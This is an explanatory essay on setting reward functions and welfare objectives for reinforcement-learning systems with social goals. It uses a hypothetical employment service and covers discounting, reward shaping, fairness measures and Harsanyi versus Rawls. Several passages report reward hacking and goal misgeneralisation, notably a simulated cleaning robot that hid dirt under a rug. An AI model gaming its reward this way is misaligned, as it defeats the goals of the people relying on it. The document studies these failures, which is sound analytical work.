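# Setting the goal of a reinforcement-learning system that optimises social outcomes

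## What it means to give a learning system a social goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trial and error, receiving a number, called the reward, after each attempt. Engineers have used it to play board games, run the cooling plant of large buildings and pick the videos a website recommends. Researchers have also applied it to social questions, such as how steeply to tax high incomes or whom a health programme should contact, where the aim is to make people better off. In all these cases, the program learns whatever behaviour raises its reward. But when the aim is social, somebody first has to decide what "better off" means, for whom, and which number will represent it.

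An employment service might have several thousand job seekers but only a hundred places a month on its training courses. Each month the staff decide who gets a course, who gets a few sessions with a job coach and who gets only general advice. The managers want a learning system to make these decisions.

### Learning from a number

At every step a reinforcement learner receives a description of the situation it faces, which the field calls the *state*. For the employment service, the state might hold each person's qualifications, months out of work and past help, together with the number of free places. The learner then picks an *action*, here an assignment of help to people. A month later a new state arrives, and with it the *reward*, which might be one point for each person in work. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. (Officials use the same word for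 what governments do, so a learned policy and a tax policy are different things.)

A good policy has to look past the next reward, because a course this month may pay off a year from now. The learner therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, and it usually counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here G is the return from month t onwards, each R is one month's reward, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Whoever sets the discount factor decides how much a person's later months matter compared with the next few, even if they think of it as a technical setting. Suppose coaching would get a certain job seeker into work at once, in a job that lasts three months, while a course would keep her out of work for six months and then lead to a job that lasts eighteen. With one point per month in work and a discount factor of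 0.9, coaching is worth about 2.7 points and the course about 4.5. With a factor of 0.8, coaching is worth about 2.4 and the course about 1.3, so the same learner with the same reward would stop sending people like her on courses.

In most machine learning, by contrast, a person supplies examples with the right answers attached, and the program learns to reproduce those answers. For job seekers this would take a file of past cases, each marked with the help that would have served that person best, and nobody has such a file. A reinforcement learner can do without it, because it needs only a score for what it did. But it has to experiment. If it always chose the action with the best record so far, it would never discover that an action with a poor early record was better. At the employment service, a failed experiment means that somebody gets the wrong help, whereas in a computer game it wastes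 only a fraction of a second. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that researchers in the field have traditionally used simulators, which can produce millions of trials at almost no cost. That probably partly explains why so much of the work on social goals takes place in artificial economies.

### A score without a rulebook

In a game such as chess, the rules define a win, so a designer can give the program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and no one will dispute that this is what playing well means. Designers do best to reward nothing else, because a program that also earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture many and still lose the game.

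The managers of an employment service have to choose how to measure its success, because no rulebook defines it. They could use the number of people in work after six months, total wages, or the share still in the same job after two years. They could also give more weight to a job for someone who has been out of work for five years than to a job for someone who lost theirs last month. Each measure favours different people, and people can disagree about which to use without any of them being wrong about the facts.

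The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when learning programs were still playing checkers. After ten to twenty hours of practice, they could already beat their programmers with tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener warned that if such a machine learned to fight from a war game whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, it might well win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, people had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

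That argument relies heavily on speed, and an employment service is slow enough that its managers can switch the system off in any month. But Wiener also held that a mismatch in pace causes trouble whichever side is slower. That worry does apply here, because the system reassigns people monthly, while it takes years to see what a course did for somebody's working life.

### From contested values to people's responses

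Giving a learner a social goal starts with values on which people differ. A *social welfare function* combines the well-being of many individuals into one number or ranking, and training uses a measurable reward as a proxy for it. The learner develops a policy that raises the reward, and the people who live under the policy respond to it. A bad choice early in this process affects everything after it, even if the learning itself goes well.

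One manager at the employment service may think the money should go where it gets the most people into work, and another that it should go to those with the worst prospects. A welfare function expresses such a view mathematically, for instance by adding up everyone's well-being or by counting only that of the worst-off person. Even a firm has to set weights like these. Rawat describes the system that orders stock for Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform, where the company treats a one-point cut in the rate of days out of stock as worth about as much as holding two fewer days of inventory. Alibaba can choose that weight on its own authority, but the employment service has to weigh one person's job against another's, using public money, so the people who lose out have some claim to a say in the decision.

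*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who train a system on human preferences must still decide which groups to sample and which welfare function to use when the answers conflict. One of the experiments the paper reviews used simple majority rule, which risks overriding minorities with legitimate views.

Even if the managers agree on a welfare function, they cannot feed well-being into a computer, because no record of it exists. The *true objective* is what they or the job seekers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy reward* is the quantity that the managers use in its place during training. In Wiener's essay, the proxy is the output of a bottle factory. The owner has programmed the factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped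 production six months earlier.

The employment service's proxy could go wrong less visibly. In a hypothetical case, the hundred course places can go either to people who have just lost a job or to people who have been out of work for years. Of a hundred newly unemployed people, 70 would be in work six months later without a course and 75 with one. Of a hundred long-term unemployed people, 10 would be in work without a course and 30 with one. If the reward counts course-takers who are in work after six months, sending the newly unemployed earns 75 points and sending the long-term unemployed earns 30. The learner will fill the courses with newly unemployed people, although this gets 5 more people into work and giving the places to the long-term unemployed would get 20 more into work.

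*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to advance the true objective or that damage it. Despite the name, the learner in this example did not cheat. It broke no rule, had no information about the true objective, and found the assignments that score best. Counting everyone in both groups would fix this particular fault, because sending the long-term unemployed would then earn 100 points and sending the recent job-losers would earn 85. The reward would still leave out whether the jobs last or pay enough to live on. If some of the help led mostly to temporary contracts that ended the week after the count, the reward would not steer the learner away from it.

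So far we have assumed that job seekers do not respond to the policy. In practice they would find out what earns a place on a course, and some would act on it, perhaps by not reporting a short spell of work that makes them look less in need. Economists study this problem in *mechanism design*, the search for rules that lead to good outcomes when participants know things that the rule-maker does not and can misreport them. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of two buyers who make sealed bids for one item. Both have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them if the winner pays the winning bid, but a rational buyer does best by bidding honestly if the winner pays the second-highest bid. A learned policy is also a set of rules, and ordinary training does not ensure that honesty is the best strategy for the people it affects.

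Responses of this kind damage the measure as well as the outcome. Once a caseworker's office depends on the six-month employment figure, staff may record doubtful cases as placements, and employers may learn to offer contracts that run just past the counting date. The figure then rises but becomes a worse guide to how job seekers are doing. This is *Goodhart's law*, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It overlaps with reward hacking, but reward hacking can happen without anyone changing their behaviour, and people can distort a measure even where no learning system is used. An employment service that automated its assignments could well have both problems, and would then train the next version of the system on the distorted figures.

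### Three kinds of system, and how far each is in use

Planners that learn in simulation set rules for an artificial economy or game, such as tax brackets for artificial workers who are learning at the same time. Their designers can compute the welfare function exactly because the simulator records every worker's income and hours. But real people may not behave like the artificial ones. Tacchetti and colleagues judged in 2025 that research on learned social mechanisms remained "largely at a proof-of-concept stage", and that practitioners do not consider the results ready for use, especially in areas such as redistribution and public health. Some planners have progressed to games with human volunteers who play for real incentives.

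More recent work on economic policy is still done in simulation. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) fitted a model economy to household and national data and let language-model agents try out tax policies in it before choosing one. Under an epidemic shock, these agents achieved a simulated GDP 10.29% higher than agents that chose without the model. The simulated distribution of household consumption had a 94.9% overlap with the observed one. The model was less accurate at predicting how individuals change their working hours, which matters for choosing taxes because the cost of a tax depends heavily on how much less people work under it.

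Allocation systems decide who gets scarce help from a programme that people depend on. The employment service's system would be one, and at least one health programme has used one. It is hard to establish how common they are. Rawat's chapter on field use covers recommendations, advertising auctions, pricing, stock control, physical systems and the training of language models, but has no section on public programmes. This is only weak evidence that allocation systems are rare, because the chapter draws mostly on companies. According to the chapter, companies deploy reinforcement learning most often where decisions repeat at high volume and feedback comes quickly. An employment service waits months for each result, which may help explain why such systems would be rare. Claims of deployment also need checking, because many papers described as "real-world" report only tests in a simulator or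 on historical data.

Companies that use the method tend to limit it to a small part of a larger system. At a Chinese budget hotel chain that Rawat describes, the learner set only the average discount for a night, a figure the managers already understood, and an ordinary optimiser divided the rooms among types of booking. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% in a pilot at five hotels. A cautious employment service might similarly let a learner adjust one number, such as the share of places reserved for the long-term unemployed, and leave individual decisions to caseworkers.

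Very large numbers of people use feeds and chatbots every day, and the reward for both is people's own reactions. YouTube logs every recommendation with the probability that it would appear, trains its recommender on those logs and tests each new version on a small share of live traffic. OpenAI built the November 2022 release of ChatGPT partly by *learning from human feedback*. People compared the program's answers, the company fitted a reward model to their comparisons, and the chatbot learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Rawat notes that this learning took place before release, so the public used a chatbot with a finished policy. People at each company decided which reactions to count, although no official chose a welfare function for either product.

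## How the reward determines what the learner develops

At the start of training, a reinforcement learner chooses actions more or less at random. By the end it behaves consistently, because the reward has strengthened some behaviours at the expense of others. This is easiest to see in *policy-gradient* methods, a widely used family in which the policy is a set of probabilities over actions and each update makes well-rewarded actions a little more likely.

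### From rewards to probabilities

Suppose the employment service's system chooses between two kinds of help for each new client. Placement puts the client in the first available job, and training sends the client on a long course. The program stores one adjustable number, θ (theta), and chooses placement with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and training with probability 1 − p. At θ = 0 the odds are even. A higher θ means more placements and a lower θ means more courses.

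After each client, the program moves θ in the direction that makes the action it has just taken more likely, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. For this formula, calculus gives a rise of (1 − p) times the return after a placement and a fall of p times the return after a course. Placements happen a fraction p of the time and courses a fraction 1 − p. If placements bring an average return of A and courses an average return of B, the average move is therefore proportional to

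p(1 − p)A − (1 − p)pB = p(1 − p)(A − B)

The difference A − B determines the direction of the updates. Placement becomes more common only if it earns more than training under the reward in use. If the two earn the same, the updates favour neither, and anything added equally to both returns cancels out. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, rely on this cancellation when they train game-playing agents. They subtract an estimate of what the agent would normally earn in that situation from every return. This makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

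The factor p(1 − p) affects how fast the learner changes. It is largest when both choices are equally likely and shrinks towards zero when the learner almost always makes the same one. Suppose placement earns 0.4 points more than training and each update moves θ by exactly the average amount. A learner that starts by placing one client in a hundred needs roughly 270 updates to place half of them, and about 33 more to place 90%. At p = 0 it would never change, however large the reward for placement, so a learner has to keep trying both options.

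A cleaning robot in a small simulated room ran into this problem. It could hide dirt under a rug with a single action, but disposing of it properly took a whole chain of them (find the dirt, pick it up, find the bin, drop it). Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, judged that random trial was unlikely to hit on the chain in time, even with a penalty for hiding dirt, and mixed recorded examples of proper disposal into the training. (The robot used a different learning method from the one above, but it had the same need to stumble on a behaviour first.)

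### Rewarding month 3 or month 24

The figures in this example are invented. 70% of clients who get a quick placement are in work at month 3, but only 20% are at month 24, because many of the jobs are short-term. 30% of clients who get training are in work at month 3, when most are still on the course, and 80% are at month 24.

If the service gives one point for each client in work at month 3, placement earns an average of 0.7 points per client and training earns 0.3. The difference is +0.4, so θ rises until nearly everyone gets a placement. If it gives the point at month 24 instead, placement earns 0.2 and training earns 0.8. The difference is then −0.6, so θ falls until nearly everyone gets training. The clients, the help on offer and the algorithm are the same in both cases, and the learning works correctly in both.

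The managers might reasonably decide to reward both dates. Without discounting, placement then earns 0.9 and training 1.1, so training wins. With a monthly discount factor γ, the later date counts for less, and since the two dates are 21 months apart, training's lead of 0.6 at month 24 shrinks by γ²¹ relative to placement's lead of 0.4 at month 3. The two are level when

0.6 × γ²¹ = 0.4, which gives γ ≈ 0.981

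The learner develops a policy of offering training if the discount factor is above that value, and placement if it is below. Raising the factor from 0.98 to 0.985 therefore changes the help that almost every client gets.

Engineers often take the discount factor from earlier work. Mohamed and colleagues used 0.99 and Osei used 0.95, both ordinary choices for simulated games, where a step is one move and the results don't affect anyone's livelihood. In the employment service's monthly system, training has the higher return with a factor of 0.99 (0.93 against 0.84 for placement), but placement has the higher return with 0.95 (0.69 against 0.52 for training). The length of a step also matters. If the system ran weekly and kept the factor of 0.99, the discount factor over a month would be about 0.957, and the learner would switch from training to placement.

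Discounting can be justified because a client may need money now, and because a process with no end date needs some discounting to keep its return finite. Uncertainty about the future is a weaker reason here, because the 80% figure already includes the risk that a course doesn't lead to a job, and discounting for that risk would count it twice. The discount factor needed for the learner to prefer training also depends on which months are rewarded. If the service rewarded every month from 3 to 24, and employment changed linearly between those dates, the learner would prefer training at any factor above about 0.948.

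Theorists increasingly treat the discount factor as part of the goal. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the reward function and the discount factor together to represent the designer's preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) derive the discount factor from preferences, as a measure of how much the difference between two futures shrinks when the same event is added before both. Their factor can vary from one event to another, so the managers could discount months spent on a course differently from months spent waiting for one, which a single fixed factor would not allow.

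### Extra rewards along the way

A learner that receives its reward only at month 24 learns slowly, so engineers often add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as *reward shaping*. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between reward's role in defining the task and its role in helping the learner find a solution. Reward shaping causes problems when the added rewards change the task.

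In the version of the example with a reward only at month 24 and no discounting, training earns 0.8 points and placement earns 0.2. To give the learner earlier feedback, an engineer adds 0.7 points for every placement. Placement now earns 0.9, and the learner switches to it. Worse, the learner gets the bonus twice when a client loses one job and finds another, so short jobs become a steady source of points.

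In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising that state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

This leaves the optimal policy unchanged whatever potentials the designer picks. The proof is mostly cancellation. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

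[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

and every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero when the process ends, only −φ(s₀) remains. The starting state is the same whatever the learner does next, so the bonuses add the same amount to every policy and cancel out of the comparison, just as a constant cancels out of A − B.

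For the employment service, the engineer could set the potential at 0.7 while a client has a job and at zero otherwise, including when the file closes at month 24. The learner gains 0.7 points as soon as it places a client and loses them when the job ends or the file closes. It therefore gets early feedback but cannot gain by moving people through a series of short jobs.

The proof concerns which policy is best, and training may still fail to find it. Adding potentials also leaves the best policy under the original reward unchanged, even if that policy is bad. Osei used potentials to guide the cleaning robot towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. But the underlying reward came from a sensor that could not distinguish a clean floor from a rug with dirt under it. After 500 practice episodes, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

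Sometimes designers want to change the optimum. Mohamed and colleagues add a term to each agent's reward for how well the other agents are doing, and describe it as shaping meant to alter which policies are best. This aim is legitimate, but the added term becomes part of the goal and needs the same justification as the rest of it.

### Whether one number can express any goal

All of this assumes that somebody can write the goal as a reward. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (2021), which he wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes the bolder claim that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. The reply *Scalar reward is not enough*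 (2021) quotes their view that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, but argues against relying on one.

Weighted combinations can express many goals. They can, for example, give extra points for jobs that go to people long out of work. But Abel and colleagues proved that a standard reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, cannot express some goals. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

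An employment service could have a goal like that if it serves two towns and its managers insist that both get the same kind of help, whether placement or training. Two policies are acceptable (placement in both towns, or training in both) and the two mixed ones are not. Each policy's return is the reward from one town plus the reward from the other. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the total of all four possible rewards, and so do the returns of the two mixed policies. So whatever rewards the managers choose, the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than both mixed ones. The managers can fix this by including what the first town received in the state that describes the second town's situation, so that the reward can penalise a mismatch. Bowling and colleagues report that a similar change to the state resolved one of Abel's original examples.

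Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked by computer whether any reward would single out each set. In nearly every condition some sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the goals people hold, so the experiment shows only that such cases are not isolated exceptions. Another of their theorems, which matters more in practice, shows that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The operators of a service who copy its reward to a new region therefore cannot assume that the reward still expresses the same goal there.

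Bowling and colleagues set out to settle the hypothesis and found exactly what it requires. A person's preferences fit a reward of the standard kind if and only if they meet five conditions:

- the person can rank any two prospects, or is truly indifferent between them;
- the ranking never goes in a circle;
- it stays the same when each prospect is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third one;
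- between a better and a worse prospect there are always odds that make a gamble on the two exactly as good as something in the middle;
- putting the same event in front of two futures scales the difference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that event.

The third condition fails for an ordinary kind of social goal, which is to do as well as possible overall while guaranteeing a minimum to one group. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which can be adapted to the employment service using invented figures. The managers want as many clients as possible to be in work, including at least 30% of the long-term unemployed.

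| Plan | All clients in work | Long-term unemployed in work |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 20% |
| Balanced | 50% | 35% |
| Intensive | 40% | 50% |

The managers prefer the balanced plan to the fast one, which misses the minimum for the long-term unemployed. Their preference changes if a coin toss will decide between the intensive plan and whichever of these two they pick. They can then expect 45% of all clients and 42.5% of the long-term unemployed to be in work if they pick the balanced plan, or 50% and 35% if they pick the fast one. Both choices meet the minimum on average, so the managers now prefer the fast plan. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because a plan that scores higher than another still does so when each is averaged with the same third plan. The managers can use training methods that accept separate constraints, or they can replace the guarantee with a penalty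 for every long-term unemployed person left out, though enough extra jobs for other people would outweigh that penalty.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a more philosophical objection to the requirement to rank everything, which is that a reward cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A manager might hold that respectful treatment and higher earnings cannot be measured on one scale, but a reward forces an exchange rate between them. The objection is right about the mathematics but less useful as a reason to avoid rewards. A service that has to fill a hundred places a month will trade these values against each other anyway, and a written reward at least lets people see the exchange rate and contest it.

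### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward that captures the goal perfectly may not produce a system that pursues it. In a policy-gradient update, the reward only multiplies the changes made to the system's stored numbers. Once training stops, those numbers remain and the reward plays no further part. Some researchers therefore say that reward is not the optimisation target. They mean that reward strengthens whatever led to high scores in training, and that the trained system need not represent the reward or aim at it.

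The distinction matters in practice when training doesn't cover every situation the system will meet, or stops while a better policy still exists. Training nearly always falls short in at least one of these ways when the system deals with people. If it met both conditions, the system would behave exactly as if it were maximising the reward.

Suppose the longest course in the employment service's training data was always the most effective one. Policies that pick the most effective course and policies that pick the longest would then make identical assignments and earn identical returns. A − B is zero, so the reward does not favour the intended rule, and the learner may develop either. If the service then extends the system to a region where the longest courses teach obsolete skills, a policy that picks by length will competently fill those courses every month, even though the reward was correct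 throughout.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Langosco and colleagues (2022) with distinguishing it from a failure of capability, in which a policy becomes clumsy in unfamiliar conditions. Clumsiness would probably show up quickly in the service's figures, but a policy that smoothly fills the wrong courses could go undetected for two years, until the employment outcomes arrive.

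*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduced the problem in simulated grid worlds and linked it to the standard practice of training for the highest average return across situations. Suppose that 1% of the service's training cases do come from places where long courses are useless. Picking by length succeeds with 20% of clients there and 80% elsewhere, while the intended rule succeeds with 80% everywhere. On average the intended rule earns 0.8 and picking by length earns 0.794. A gap of 0.006 produces a very weak training signal, and training may well stop before that signal has any effect.

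The paper instead proposes minimising the worst *regret* across situations, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets. In the example, picking by length has a regret of 0.6 in the rare places, and this counts in full however rare those places are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret. In the experiments, training methods based on regret were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than standard ones, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

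An employment service would struggle to use this remedy as it stands. Nobody knows the best achievable outcome for a client, so nobody can calculate the regret, and the method can only emphasise situations that appear somewhere in training. Still, the managers can apply the result by asking for training cases, even a few, in which the longer course is not the better one, and for a test that reports results on those cases separately from the average.

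### Choosing among trained agents

Designers usually train many versions of a system, with different rewards and settings, so they must also choose which one to keep. This choice is not part of any reward function, but Mohamed and colleagues show in two games about shared resources that a lot can depend on the measure designers use to make it.

In the game Clean Up, five agents earn one point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a nearby river, and cleaning the river earns no points. Agents trained only on their own apples rarely clean, so the group harvests little. To encourage cooperation, Mohamed and colleagues added various social terms to the learning process. One of them, *inequity aversion*, penalises an agent for having either less or more than the others. When agents could see one another's true rewards and the penalty for being ahead was strong, they harvested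 nothing in any of the tuning runs, which left their rewards equal. The researchers suspect that an agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, so the penalty outweighed the point it earned.

The same preference worked much better when each agent estimated the others' rewards from its own experience and included what they could expect to earn soon. An agent at the river then looked less poor, because apples were about to grow for it.

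Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 configurations of the five-agent game, using three tuning runs for each. They picked one configuration for its collective return (the total harvest) and one for its Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls sharply if any agent gets almost nothing. They then retrained both from scratch in eight runs. The configuration chosen on collective return harvested 1,405 apples, with a Nash welfare of 65, and its poorest agent averaged about 5 apples. The one chosen on Nash welfare harvested 1,353, with a Nash welfare of 270, and its poorest agent averaged about 250. The 52-apple difference in total harvest is well within the variation between runs, so the more equal group lost little or no output.

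No agent received Nash welfare as a reward, so the results do not show that training agents to maximise it makes them fair. Nash welfare was used only to choose among configurations that had already been trained, and the two it separated had learned from different rewards. In the less equal group, each agent's reward gave weight to the others' true rewards alongside its own, while the more equal group used inequity aversion with estimated rewards. Choosing by Nash welfare did not guarantee a fair outcome either. Among configurations with the less equal group's preference, the one with the best Nash welfare in tuning harvested 1,710 apples in the fresh runs and left one agent with nothing.

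The second game, Commons Harvest, shows that high Nash welfare does not necessarily mean cooperation. Seven agents share patches of apples that regrow only while some apples remain, and they can fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target. For the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, choosing by Nash welfare instead of collective return raised equality by lowering output to the level of agents with no social term.

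| Commons Harvest agents | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity-averse, chosen on collective return | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
| Inequity-averse, chosen on Nash welfare | 209 | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| No social term | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |

Unlike in Clean Up, the total fell as the poorest agent gained, and the group did no better than agents given no reason to cooperate. A control group whose agents took no account of one another had the highest Nash welfare in the game, 42.

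## Choosing whose welfare counts and how to add it up

Mohamed and colleagues used total harvest and Nash welfare, both social welfare functions, to choose among their trained agents. A designer who gives a learning system a social goal has to decide whose outcomes to count, then choose a social welfare function to combine them.

The employment service could count the welfare of each job seeker or of groups, such as its two towns. If it counts towns, a town's average can rise while its long-term unemployed do worse. The service could also include employers, or people outside the programme who might lose a vacancy to a newly trained client. The welfare of anyone it leaves out has no effect on the reward, whatever formula it uses.

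The people on the list can also have different weights. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) define welfare as a weighted average of people's well-being, with weights that the planner chooses, and they point out that equal weights are a value judgement too. On their account, even a program trained only to predict accurately has a welfare function, in which the benefit to each person is a correct prediction and everyone has equal weight.

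### From the sum to the worst-off person

Suppose the service can choose among three policies for two clients, Ana and Ben, and measures their well-being by how many months each works over the next year. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Equal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 23.04 | 4.8 |

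A *utilitarian* planner maximises the sum of individual welfare and picks the uneven policy. A *Nash welfare* planner maximises the product and picks the middle one. An *egalitarian* planner maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off and picks the equal one.

All three planners use a member of one family, the *power means*, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, write as

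Wₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here each x is one person's well-being, which must be positive, n is the number of people, and p is at most 1. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the nth root of the product, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the smallest x.

Lower values of p favour equality because they shrink large numbers more than small ones. With p = 0.5, the formula adds up square roots, so Ana's 10 months shrink to 3.16 while Ben's single month stays at 1. The uneven policy therefore scores 4.16, and the middle one scores 4.45.

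In this example, the uneven policy is best when p is above about 0.77, the middle policy when p is between −1 and about 0.77, and the equal policy when p is below −1. A planner who lowers p from 0.78 to 0.76 has hardly changed their view of fairness, but Ana loses four months of work and Ben gains three. Kim and colleagues warn that such jumps make p hard to choose.

Network engineers know the same family as *α-fairness*, where α is 1 − p. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) train agents on it directly in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds a small constant to each agent's expected return, raises the result to the power α, and divides the agent's prospective gain by it. With α = 1, a point for an agent with an expected return of 1 counts about ten times as much as a point for an agent with an expected return of 10. In versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest,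 they report fairer outcomes and higher totals than when agents were trained on the sum of returns. The agents trained on the sum were already optimising the total, so they presumably got stuck on a poor joint strategy. The new method can get stuck too, because it is only guaranteed to settle where no agent can improve the objective by changing its behaviour alone.

The *generalised Gini function* attaches weights to ranks instead:

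W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎

The lowest outcome is x₍₁₎, the next lowest is x₍₂₎, and so on. The weights add up to 1, with the largest on the lowest outcome and a smaller one on each higher outcome. For Ana and Ben, the uneven policy scores highest when the worse-off person's weight is 0.55, the middle one when it is 0.59, and the equal one when it is 0.65.

The better-known Gini *index* measures only inequality, which makes it a bad objective. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an outcome in which two people lose 1 and 2 with one in which they each lose 3. The second scores better on the index, although it leaves both people worse off. Training on such an index could easily leave everyone equally badly off, much like the inequity-averse agents that harvested nothing.

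### Fair on average or fair every time

So far, each policy has had a certain outcome. Now suppose there is one place on a course, which is worth 10 months of work to whoever gets it, and the loser gets none. If a coin decides, Ana and Ben can each expect 5 months, and the product of their expected returns is 25. But whichever way the coin lands, one of them has 10 months and the other has 0. The product is then always 0, so the expected product is 0 as well. (The sum is 10 either way, which is why utilitarians need not worry about the order of averaging.)

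A planner can judge fairness before the event (*ex ante*), by averaging returns across possible outcomes and then applying the welfare function, or after it (*ex post*), by applying the function to each outcome and then averaging. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the ex post version because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, reply that expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment when the welfare function is non-linear, and that the planner must use the welfare of expected returns. Non-linearity explains why the two versions differ, but it is no reason to think the ex ante version is fairer.

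More practically, Kim and colleagues recommend expected welfare when a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. Winnings from a monthly lottery for a small travel grant would even out over a few years. Most people get only one chance at retraining, so expected welfare, the ex post version, seems the better choice there.

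If decisions repeat, there is a further average to take, over time. Hall and colleagues study planners who control a system continuously, and they illustrate the problem with a task that two agents must do in each of two rounds. One agent can do it alone at a cost of 10, or both can share it at a cost of 8 each. An egalitarian planner wants the largest cost to be as small as possible, and can work that out in four ways:

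| Arrangement | Each round, expected costs | Each round, actual costs | Whole period, expected costs | Whole period, actual costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each round | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the planner judges actual costs round by round, sharing is best and taking turns is no better than leaving everything to chance. If the planner judges the whole period instead, no arrangement is better than taking turns. All four columns use the same welfare function, so an engineer could not work out which arrangement to build from a law or contract that requires "egalitarian" treatment.

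Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator dividing spare buses between a city and a suburb for a week. Planning by expected benefits gave the two areas nearly equal gains in a typical week, but left a large gap when city demand was high every day. Tracking what each area had actually received kept the gap much smaller in both kinds of week.

### Harsanyi, Rawls and the case for the product

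In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three main premises, a planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The premises are that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that the planner does the same, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everybody affected is indifferent.

The coin toss shows why, if we treat months of work as utility. Ana and Ben each expect 5 months from the toss, so both are indifferent between it and a certain 5 months each. The planner must then be indifferent too. A planner who maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of the values of (10, 0) and (0, 10), so (5, 5) must be worth that average. The same argument applies to every other mixture of outcomes, and only a weighted sum (plus, at most, a constant) always values the average of some outcomes at the average of their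 values.

Anyone who prefers another formula has to reject one of the premises. A planner who maximises the product of expected returns values the toss at 25 and each of its results at 0, and so does not rank risks by expected utility. A planner who maximises the expected product does rank them that way, but strictly prefers (5, 5) to the toss when neither Ana nor Ben does. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the premise about the planner is the one to give up. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to one place, tossing a coin seems fairer than simply giving it to Ana, but a planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions and weighs them equally sees no difference. This is a serious objection, because the premise looks like a mere requirement of consistency. (It includes the mixing condition that a guaranteed minimum for the long-term unemployed violated in the previous section.)

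The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment, in which people assume an equal chance of being anyone and therefore choose the highest average. Someone who might equally be Ana or Ben expects 5.5 months under the uneven policy and 4.8 under the equal one. Rawls argued that people in this position have no grounds for assigning such probabilities. Since the agreement would bind them for life, he thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, which under the uneven policy is one month of work.

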